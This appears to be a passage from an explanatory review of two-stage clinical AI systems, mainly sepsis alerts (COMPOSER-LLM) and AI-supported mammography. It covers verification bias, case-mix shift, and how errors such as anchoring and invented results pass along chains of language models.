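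The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of septic patients. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although many were probably so ill that staff needed no alert. The score also still seems to depend partly on what clinicians do. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a lactate test, a common first step when staff suspect sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

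Repeated scoring causes another problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most evaluations do, they found an area under the curve of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked each hourly score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4%. Many hospitals mute alerts for eight hours after the first one to spare their staff, in effect filtering out patients the model has already flagged. Muting lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, and Tuttle and colleagues suspect that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Their hospitals had not retrained the model, which may be why the hourly area under the curve was lower than the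 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found in a similar analysis.

### Why missed patients stay hidden

Clinicians discover a false alarm when they examine the patient and find nothing, but no such check reveals a missed case. The pipeline gives that patient no further tests, and if they recover slowly, go to another hospital or die of what looks like something else, nobody connects the outcome to the screening score. Hospitals therefore overestimate the model's sensitivity in use, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

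In the running example, 200 of 10,000 patients have the condition, and the screening model finds 180 of them. Suppose staff later diagnose 5 of the 20 it missed, and the hospital counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy.

| | True number | Number in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the condition | 180 | 180 |
| Flagged, without it | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Not flagged, with the condition | 20 | 5 |
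| Not flagged, without it | 7,840 | 7,855 |
| **Sensitivity** | **90%** | **97%** |

The distortion is larger for a worse model. A model that found only 120 of the 200 cases would have a sensitivity of 60%, but if a quarter of its missed cases were also discovered later, the sensitivity calculated from the records would be 120 out of 140, or 86%.

Specificity comes out almost right in this table because the hospital assumes undiagnosed patients are healthy. Researchers often drop unverified patients from the calculation instead. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, this makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Specificity looks too low because most of the dropped patients are healthy people who correctly tested negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*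 gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a cut-off, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it.

Testing a sample of unflagged patients can correct the bias, but the same study found that the corrections fail when the sample contains few missed cases. In the running example, a random sample of 400 of the 7,860 unflagged patients would contain one missed case on average. More than a third of such samples would contain none, and the hospital would then estimate a sensitivity of 100%. A sample with two would give an estimate of 82%.

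In sepsis, the definition itself causes the bias. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody suspected was recorded as not having sepsis. An alert can also prompt the culture and antibiotics that later make it look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the four health systems switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. Running a model silently prevents its scores from influencing who gets tested, but it doesn't reveal the sepsis that staff overlooked.

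### Mammography, the best-tested case

Breast screening makes missed cancers easier to count, because they often cause symptoms within a year or two and a cancer registry will record them. Researchers can therefore measure what radiologists missed by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a model that decides how much reading each mammogram gets. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored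 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on these marks after reading the images unaided. The software produced no score for 368 examinations, which got the standard two readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome after two years of follow-up.

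| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and other reports describe a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the interval-cancer rate in the AI group was not more than 20% higher than in the other group, but it did not show that the rate was lower.

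The rise in sensitivity also has more than one possible explanation. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from any due to chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and the software did not increase detection of the lowest-grade early lesions. Results from later screening rounds will help separate these explanations.

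The trial also cannot separate the effect of routing from the effects of showing radiologists the score and the marks on the images. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, so that they would recall fewer women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk one. Radiologists still often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed in its highest-risk 1%, even though they were told to recall all of them except obvious false positives.

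MASAI used one country's screening programme, one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a literature review up to 2025, supports AI as a second reader in programmes that validate it locally, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

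### Removing patients or reordering the queue

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read the images of the women with the lowest scores. A screening model can have a smaller role, changing only the order in which radiologists work, or a larger one, removing patients from human review.

Suppose 60 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. If they are read in order of arrival, the average wait is about two and a half hours. If the model wrongly puts an urgent scan last, that patient waits nearly five hours. The delay could be serious for a stroke patient, but a radiologist still reads the scan. If the model removes the scan from the queue, the mistake lasts until the patient returns with symptoms. If new scans keep jumping ahead, a low-ranked scan may never be read, so a hospital that reorders its queue needs a maximum waiting time. Reordering also largely avoids verification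 bias, because a radiologist reads every scan and the hospital learns how often the low-ranked ones were abnormal.

Abdelqader and colleagues similarly accept AI that prioritises images if the hospital has safeguards, such as local validation and mandatory human review, but advise against unsupervised triage of patients unless formal evidence supports it.

The evidence for removal is strongest where many results are normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found that software could clear about 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%. At that sensitivity, about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays would go unread. Radiologists' own sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, so the software compares well. However, radiologists would still miss some of the abnormal X-rays that the software passed on, so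 its misses add to theirs, except where both would have missed the same X-ray. Removal therefore makes sense mainly if radiologists use the time it frees to read the remaining images better or sooner. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for choosing the cut-off in mammography, developed on 114,229 past examinations.

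Sepsis screening fits neither description neatly, because unflagged patients still get their usual care. That care protects them only as long as staff don't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. Shashikumar and colleagues recommend using the model as a second check alongside usual care, and warn that a low score can create false confidence when much of the patient's data is missing.

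## The assessment model and the patients it receives

Most patients flagged by a sepsis screen have a fast heart rate, a fever or an abnormal blood count, but only some have sepsis. COMPOSER-LLM, the two-stage system at UC San Diego, uses the clinical notes to distinguish patients with sepsis from the others.

### COMPOSER-LLM step by step

COMPOSER, the screening model, scores emergency patients every hour, starting two hours after triage. For scores in the middle band, from 0.5 to 0.75, Shashikumar and colleagues designed a four-step assessment:

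1. Software cuts all the patient's notes since admission into overlapping passages of a few hundred words. For each of about fifty signs and symptoms, it picks the five passages closest in meaning to that sign.
2. The LLM, an open model called Mixtral 8x7B, reads those passages and answers whether the sign is present, with a short justification. It answers three times, and the majority answer counts.
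3. A likelihood calculator uses the answers to rank 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 illnesses that can resemble it, such as heart failure, pulmonary embolism and alcohol withdrawal.
4. The system alerts the nurse only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

The calculator applies Bayes' rule to each condition D:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … ÷ P(signs)

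P(D) is how common the condition is, and P(sign | D) is the share of patients with the condition who have the sign. The calculator multiplies these shares as if the signs occurred independently among patients with the same condition. But a patient with a fever usually has raised inflammatory markers too, so the calculator counts some evidence twice. This probably distorts the probabilities more than the ranking, and the alert depends only on the ranking.

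The shares are not medical facts either. In the full system, the researchers tuned them on patients from September 2023. *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Shashikumar and Nemati) lists the values for a simpler calculator that considers only sepsis. Fever has a value of 0.9, but low blood pressure has 0.05, which would mean that only one septic patient in twenty has it. These values make sense only as weights, so a physician could not check them against a textbook. The weight for low blood pressure may be small because COMPOSER has already used the patient's blood pressure.

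### What the notes added

Shashikumar and colleagues compared three versions, first on records from late 2023 and then on live patients in May and June 2024, with the alerts hidden from staff.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the sepsis-only calculator | With the ranking of 19 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past records** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 31.9% | 52.9% |
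| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.0087 |
| **Live patients, alerts hidden** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0086 |

The live test included 139 septic patients. At these rates, COMPOSER alone and the full system would each find about 98 of them, but COMPOSER alone would also flag about 290 patients without sepsis, compared with about 70 for the full system. The LLM did no worse in the live test, even though it often had only a half-written note to read.

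The sensitivity figures exclude septic patients whom COMPOSER never scored above 0.5, so the whole pipeline detects fewer than 72% of septic patients.

The large gain in positive predictive value also depends partly on the lenient rule for counting false alarms mentioned earlier, which used the rank of severe sepsis. The sepsis-only calculator produces no ranking, so the rule could not have improved its results. It removed about four in ten false alarms, which may be closer to what staff would notice. Ranking rival diagnoses could well bring a real benefit, because notes that describe heart failure should push sepsis down the list, but the study cannot separate that benefit from the effect of the rule.

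Two physicians from the research team then reviewed the charts of 50 patients whose alerts had counted as false. They agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. *COMPOSER-LLM* counts such alerts as useful and reports an "effective" positive predictive value above 80%. This figure is generous. For scores in the middle band, the system sends an alert only if the LLM finds a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes, so the reviewers were bound to find many such patients. The suspicion usually comes from the physician who wrote the note, so an alert would have told that physician little, though it might have sped up treatment because none of these patients had received antibiotics yet.

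### After the system went live

UC San Diego switched its two emergency departments from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* compares 2,539 alerts from the 20 months before the switch with 1,978 from the eight months after it. Staff answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the switch and 18–22% after. The rate predicted by a statistical model that adjusted for season, patient numbers and patients' other illnesses exceeded the actual rate by 5% to 15%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not statistically significant.

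A before-and-after study has no comparison group from the same months. If the departments also trained staff on sepsis in autumn 2024, or if nurses grew used to the alerts, any resulting change would look like an effect of the LLM. The statistical model can adjust only for factors the researchers measured.

The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. "No infection suspected" records a clinician's opinion, and the LLM filters alerts using much the same opinion, because it looks for suspected infection in the clinicians' notes. If the LLM only withheld alerts on patients whose physicians had not mentioned infection, staff would agree with more of the remaining alerts and the measure would improve, but the system would no longer alert anyone to septic patients whose infections nobody suspected. To rule this out, the researchers would need to count the septic patients whose alerts the LLM withheld.

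The antibiotic times are only mildly reassuring. The LLM can delay an alert while it waits for a note, but this affects only some patients, so the delay could easily leave the median unchanged. A quarter of patients waited more than 249 minutes for antibiotics before the switch and more than 280 after it.

The alert counts are also odd, averaging about 127 a month before the switch and 247 after, although the LLM was supposed to reduce alerts. The most likely explanation is that the two counts cover different sets of alerts, since Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 a month for COMPOSER alone.

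### Why a model can do worse behind a screen

A screening model passes on a mix of patients that differs from the general population. This difference is called case-mix shift, and medical researchers call the same problem in laboratory tests and scans the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. An assessment model developed on all patients and then placed behind a screen moves from a group where the disease is rarer to one where it is more common, so its specificity will probably fall and its sensitivity may rise.

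The assessment model's specificity falls after screening because specificity depends on what the patients without the disease have instead. A model can easily rule out sepsis in someone with a sprained ankle, but the screen has already removed such patients. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach biopsies, describes specificity as dependent on patients' other illnesses and sensitivity as dependent on how severe the disease is.

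In the running example, 9,800 of 10,000 patients don't have the condition. Suppose that 1,000 of these 9,800 have an illness that resembles it, and that the assessment model wrongly flags 54% of them and 5% of the other 8,800. Suppose also that the screening model passes on 800 of the 1,000 patients with the similar illness and 1,160 of the other 8,800.

| Patients without the condition | All | Wrongly flagged | After screening | Wrongly flagged |
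|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a similar illness | 1,000 | 540 | 800 | 432 |
| Others | 8,800 | 440 | 1,160 | 58 |
| Total | 9,800 | 980 | 1,960 | 490 |
| **Specificity** | | **90%** | | **75%** |

The assessment model and its error rate for each kind of patient are unchanged, but its specificity drops from 90% to 75% because lookalikes make up 41% of the screened group and only 10% of the original one. As a result, the clinician gets 490 false alarms from the model instead of 196.

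Calibration can fail at the same time. Across all 10,000 patients, the assessment model flags 170 true cases and 980 false ones, so a developer who calibrates it on everyone will assign flagged patients a risk of about 15%. After screening, it flags 153 true cases and 490 false ones, so their real risk is about 24%. A physician who sees 15% may hold off on a blood culture that they would have ordered at 24%. If a developer instead calibrates the model on a sample where half the patients have the condition, the risks it gives to real patients will be too high.

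An assessment model would avoid the calibration problem only if it used all of the screening model's data perfectly, because the screening result would then add no information. An LLM that reads notes falls far short of this, and it is included because it uses different data.

The positive predictive value of COMPOSER-LLM also depends on the choice of patients. When Shashikumar and colleagues looked only at patients for whom clinicians had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, it rose from 52.9% to 80.1% on past records, and COMPOSER's rose from 22.6% to 55.4%. Neither model had improved, but the researchers' definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which they identify from cultures and antibiotics, so selecting these patients had already confirmed most of that half of the diagnosis.

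A test can also look more accurate in a narrower group of patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who already had symptoms. A hospital therefore needs to revalidate the assessment model on patients who pass the screen whenever it changes the screening threshold. Counting only patients who scored above 0.5 makes COMPOSER-LLM's sensitivity look better than the whole pipeline's, but it was the right way to test the second stage.

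A model tested on the right group of patients can still give risk estimates that don't transfer between hospitals. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system for finding self-harm cases in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. An LLM screened every note, the same LLM extracted evidence from the flagged notes, and a simple statistical classifier made the final decision. Self-harm cases made up 1.1–1.7% of all notes and 21–27% of those that passed the screen. The researchers trained the classifier only on notes that had passed the screen at one Melbourne hospital. Its probabilities did not fully match the actual rates at any of the three hospitals where they tested it, but recalibrating it on each hospital's own cases improved the match at all three.

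### Extracting findings or giving a diagnosis

Shashikumar and colleagues also tried asking the LLM directly whether the patient had sepsis. Scores above 0.75 still triggered alerts automatically, so the LLM's answer affected only patients in the middle band. Sensitivity fell to 34.4% and positive predictive value to 35.1%. This version detected fewer than half as many septic patients as the extraction version.

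The comparison somewhat favored the extraction version over the direct question. For the direct question, the LLM received five passages from the notes, while the extraction version searched the notes again for each of about fifty signs. The researchers had also tuned the calculator on their own hospital's patients. Mixtral dates from 2023, and a newer LLM that read the whole record might do much better.

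Newer models still show a similar gap in some tasks. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) tested eleven LLMs on invented patient notes. The models extracted risk factors such as smoking and blood pressure almost perfectly, but were only moderately good at assigning the final risk category. When the researchers put the extracted values into a fixed formula, agreement with the correct category improved substantially for all eleven models. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) gives LLMs' poor arithmetic as one reason to use an external calculator. Pabalan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) write in *American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* that LLMs also apply diagnostic criteria inconsistently.

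The self-harm study separates the two roles most clearly because the researchers had both the LLM's own verdict and a classifier that used its output. The LLM recognised 93–96% of the self-harm notes that reached it, but only 39–50% of its self-harm labels were correct. When the classifier made the decision, 71–85% of the labels were correct, and the whole system found 80–85% of cases. Part of that change is the usual trade-off, with fewer false alarms but more missed cases. But F1, a score that reflects both kinds of error, rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, which moving a threshold would not normally achieve.

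The LLM's free-text reasoning helped the classifier more than its quotations from the notes did. The classifier scored 0.859 out of a possible 1 with the note alone, 0.879 with the quotations added and 0.897 with the reasoning added instead. The LLM's judgement was therefore useful, provided that a model trained on labelled cases made the final decision.

COMPOSER-LLM also relies on the LLM's judgement, since "organ dysfunction" and "suspicion of bacterial infection" have to be inferred rather than copied from a note. Shashikumar and Nemati show how Mixtral and the smaller Llama-3 8B answered nine questions about one patient. The models agreed on eight, including fever and blood pressure, but disagreed on organ dysfunction. Mixtral answered yes, citing low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, although it had just answered that both were normal. Llama answered no, although it had cited worsening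 kidney function as a reason to suspect infection. Across all patients, the two versions of COMPOSER-LLM performed almost equally well, and the hardware for Llama cost about a fifth as much per hour.

If the LLM gave the diagnosis itself, it could use anything in the notes, whereas the calculator can use only the fifty signs on its list. For the 71-year-old woman in the first section, the main clue that she might not have sepsis was her new blood pressure tablet, but the calculator would ignore it because medicines are not on the list. However, a physician can check a sign such as "temperature 38.9 °C" against the chart in seconds, and one wrong answer out of fifty may not change the ranking, whereas a wrong diagnosis from the LLM would have no other answers to offset it. The hospital could also adjust the calculator to its own patients without changing the LLM. An LLM asked only about individual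 signs also does not need to see the screening score, which might otherwise bias its answers towards the first model's.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), which screens for type 2 diabetes, reverses the division of labour. Conventional software extracts the facts from the record, and an LLM trained for the task predicts whether the patient will develop diabetes within a year. The system converts the probabilities the LLM assigns to its possible answers into a calibrated risk. This removes one drawback of a direct diagnosis, because the hospital gets a number and can set a threshold.

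### Two-stage systems in other specialties

The evidence for the other two-stage systems from 2026 comes from past records, not from use in patient care. The system most similar to COMPOSER-LLM comes from the same university and predicts sudden deterioration in patients on hospital wards. Ghanbari, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Data for: DETERIO-LLM*, used an LLM to re-examine only borderline alerts, which removed 46.5% of the false alerts in that range with similar sensitivity. They tested the system on 1,000 inpatients, 46 of whom deteriorated. The second stage cut false alarms much as it did for sepsis, but the reported results imply that, at the best threshold, the whole system flagged about 72 patients and found only 22 of the 46.

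Wu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates*, predicted deaths in hospital from 174,292 emergency visits in China and the United States. Most of their improvement came from stricter thresholds, which raised the positive predictive value from 9.8–18.8% to 32.5–40.5%, depending on the hospital. An LLM filter then raised it by a further 11.5% in external validation. The filter worked from the risk factors behind the first model's score, so it could add medical knowledge but not, as COMPOSER-LLM does, new facts about the patient. The system was right about more than 98% of the patients it rated low-risk, but fewer than 5% of patients admitted from emergency departments typically die in hospital, so this figure would be high even for a weak model.

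Some pipelines use language models for both screening and assessment. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (2026), a small open model searched every section of older patients' notes for worries about memory or thinking, with instructions that favoured sensitivity. The larger GPT-4o then examined the flagged sections. The researchers chose this arrangement to balance cost against accuracy.

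Computing time matters less when the notes are short. Chen and colleagues estimate that their whole pipeline would need about two minutes a day on one graphics processor to handle a large hospital's 260 to 300 daily triage notes. By their timings, running the detailed extraction on every note would take about eleven minutes. Saving nine minutes would hardly justify a screening stage, so the main benefit of screening there is that the classifier learns from a set of notes in which about one in four describes self-harm, instead of about one in seventy.

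## How errors pass from one model to the next

An assessment model gets its patients from the screening model, and in many designs it gets some of its information there too. The handoff from one stage to the next may be a score, a label, a summary or the raw record. A faulty handoff can cause a later model to make an error it would not have made on its own. Two models can also make the same mistake independently, but that is mainly a problem for the validation stage.

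### Anchoring on an earlier conclusion

If the handoff for the dizzy 71-year-old woman opens with "flagged for sepsis", the LLM may list her low blood pressure as a sign of sepsis and leave out her new blood pressure tablet, which it would have named as a possible cause if it had read the notes without the label. Psychologists call this anchoring, because the first conclusion pulls later judgements towards it.

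Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's diagnoses affected 21 versions of eight LLMs. The models worked through 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with a clinician's list of likely diagnoses, and were told to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though part of that gain was copying. A label from another model might influence a model more or less than a clinician's list does.

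Newer models still give too much weight to whatever comes first. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on assigning emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. With complete structured records, the models' agreement with the correct level was 0.59 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was lower when they read a conversation between nurse and patient instead, and it did not improve as the conversation went on. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the models' answers, but deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Turning on reasoning did not help most models. When the models could choose when to decide, the best one scored 0.295 on 50 conversations, while three emergency clinicians scored at least 0.89 on the same ones.

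*CLIMB* (2026) found a similar pattern in patients with two equally severe illnesses. GPT-5.6 identified the illness whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other. Both studies examined the order of evidence within one model's input. They suggest that a label from another model does more harm at the top of a handoff than at the end, but neither study tested this.

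### ASCENT and the problem of several steps

In a longer chain, a model may build on a conclusion that itself rested on an earlier one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ASCENT* with patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions. They divided each description into the parts of a medical record, such as history, physical examination and laboratory results, in the order a doctor would learn them. Physicians wrote or revised the findings, the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning for every step. At each of the test set's 305 steps, the model had to name the suspected diagnosis, and another LLM compared its answer with the physicians'.

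In the main test, the model saw the physicians' diagnoses from the earlier steps. In a second test, it saw its own earlier diagnoses instead. The best model in the main test was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Step | With the physicians' earlier diagnoses | With its own earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
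| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Choi and colleagues also report that o3-mini gave a wrong diagnosis in 275 of the 305 cases and did not recover at a later step in any of them. An open model they had trained on ASCENT's data fell even further, from 0.54 to 0.01.

Earlier mistakes alone cannot explain a drop this large. At step 1 there is no earlier diagnosis to get wrong, so the two tests should give the same score, yet o3-mini's fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Something else in the second test, perhaps the prompt or the scoring, must have lowered it, and probably lowered the later scores too. Another experiment in the study supports this conclusion. On 75 cases, the researchers replaced only the most recent correct diagnosis with one that was too vague, too specific or unrelated, and o3-mini's F1 fell by at most 0.05.

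The recovery rate is also hard to interpret. The 305 test items are steps taken from roughly 124 patients, so 275 cannot be a count of patients. If the analysis treated each step as a separate case, the model had no later step at which to recover, and a rate of zero would not show that it was unable to.

ASCENT therefore provides little evidence about newer models. GPT-5.2, the most recent in the study, scored 0.53 with the physicians' diagnoses, and the researchers never ran it on its own. The results of Lopez and colleagues suggest that one wrong conclusion lowers a recent reasoning model's accuracy by only a few points. A chain of several wrong conclusions could well lower accuracy further, but how much is unknown.

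### Dropped facts and guesses that harden

Suppose a 58-year-old man who takes a blood thinner has hit his head. The summary passed to the assessment model reads "minor head injury, alert, normal examination" and leaves out the drug. The assessment model rates his risk as low, which is reasonable given the summary, but the drug makes bleeding inside the skull considerably more likely. A validation model that saw only the summary and the assessment would find them consistent.

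Omissions are common in AI-written notes, which later models will increasingly read. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes (software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation) wrote about the same 142 consultations. Omissions made up 23.1% of verified errors and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. The share of notes with any verified error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the standard was, so a single error rate for scribes means little.

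One model can also pass a guess to the next as if it were a fact. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that inferred HIV from a patient's medicines, which included co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, and kept returning to Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Patients also take both drugs after chemotherapy, and the likelier diagnosis was a relapsed lymphoma. Only one model was involved, and a reader of its reasoning could see why it had inferred HIV. If it had passed on only "HIV-positive", the next model's input would not have shown that this was a guess.

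*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a tidy output that the next model treats as more reliable than it is. A small example occurs in the two-stage sepsis system at UC San Diego, where the calculator gets the same "yes" whether the LLM's three answers about a symptom all agreed or split 2–1.

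In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how guesses in a medical record pass from one LLM to another. They took real intensive care records, had an LLM rewrite one passage, and made a second version of that passage with one unsupported diagnosis added as a possibility. A second LLM then summarised each version of the record. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not. Summaries that included it nearly always still called it a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed.

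An unsupported diagnosis may affect the next model even when it is passed on as uncertain. The UC San Diego system checks the notes for suspected bacterial infection, so a scribe's unsupported "possible urinary infection" could meet that condition without a confirmed diagnosis. A clinician on Liu and colleagues' team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

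The same study found that AI-written summaries of earlier notes made later summaries slightly worse than copied human text of the same length did. AI rewording of the copied text did no harm, so the damage came from the summaries' content, not their style. The effect was about half the size of the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries, not of alerts or diagnoses, so the effect on decision support is an inference.

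### Misread scores and missing results

A model can misinterpret a score even when it receives the correct number. An LLM that receives "sepsis score 14/100" from the revised Epic Sepsis Model could easily describe it as a 14% risk, or as low, although 14 was the threshold at which the model identified 60% of septic patients at the University of Michigan. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the number is passed on correctly but its connection to what it measures is lost. For example, a later model might treat an LLM's 90% confidence that the notes mention a fever as a 90% chance of sepsis.

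Mixed-up units cause the same kind of error. British hospitals report blood sugar in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre. A value of 18 is dangerously high in the first unit and dangerously low in the second, and the treatments are opposite. Wrong medicine names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback from clinicians in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025). This is a share of that feedback and not an error rate, but it suggests that a model reading a dose from an AI-written note should check it against the prescription.

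The hardest failures to notice leave nothing in the record. If the laboratory's connection to the screening software breaks, the software may fill in a normal white-cell count for the 71-year-old woman, and her score drops from 0.64 to 0.42, below the threshold of 0.50. Or the screening model may stop, and the database may store a zero in place of the score. The next stage then treats the zero as "low risk". In both cases the ward sees no alert, just as it would for a healthy patient.

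LLMs add another way for errors to arise, because a model that lacks an input may invent it. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, built chains of three models to diagnose real patients with abdominal pain. One model requested tests, the next interpreted the laboratory values and the last gave the diagnosis. The researchers used 1,190 patients to choose the best model for each task, then tested the chain of those models on another 1,190. It was right 67.7% of the time, while the best of their other chains was right 77.4% of the time. They identified that best chain using the same test patients, so its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated.

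In the chain of best components, the diagnosis model invented test results for 13.9% of patients, compared with 0.4% in the better chain. Bedi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model that requested tests, which sometimes stopped too early. But they judged the information insufficient for only 7.1% of patients, so the diagnosis model must also have invented results when it had enough information. They suspect that it had trouble with the format of the other models' output, since it had diagnosed 78% of patients correctly when it did all three tasks itself. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may invent less, but the study's more lasting lesson is that a model's score on its own task does not predict how it will perform on another model's output.

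### How far errors grow along a chain

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared one LLM with teams of LLMs on six sets of non-medical tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They measured how many errors built up in each system's working, relative to a single model.

| Arrangement | Errors relative to one model | Tasks completed |
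|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate models that never communicate | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Models that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| A coordinating model that checks the others | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| A coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The figure of 17.2 comes from models that never see each other's work, so it does not measure errors passing from one model to the next. These models' mistakes go unchecked into the combined answer. The lower figure for systems with a coordinator is consistent with the case for a validation stage, although those systems still made more than four times as many errors as one model. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between systems, an increase in errors in the working no longer predicted how many tasks a system completed.

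Their planning game is structured most like a clinical pipeline, because its steps have to happen in a strict order. Every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single model on this task. The researchers attribute this to effort wasted on dividing up a task that one model could do directly. That is a reason to doubt long chains, but it is not evidence about handoffs.

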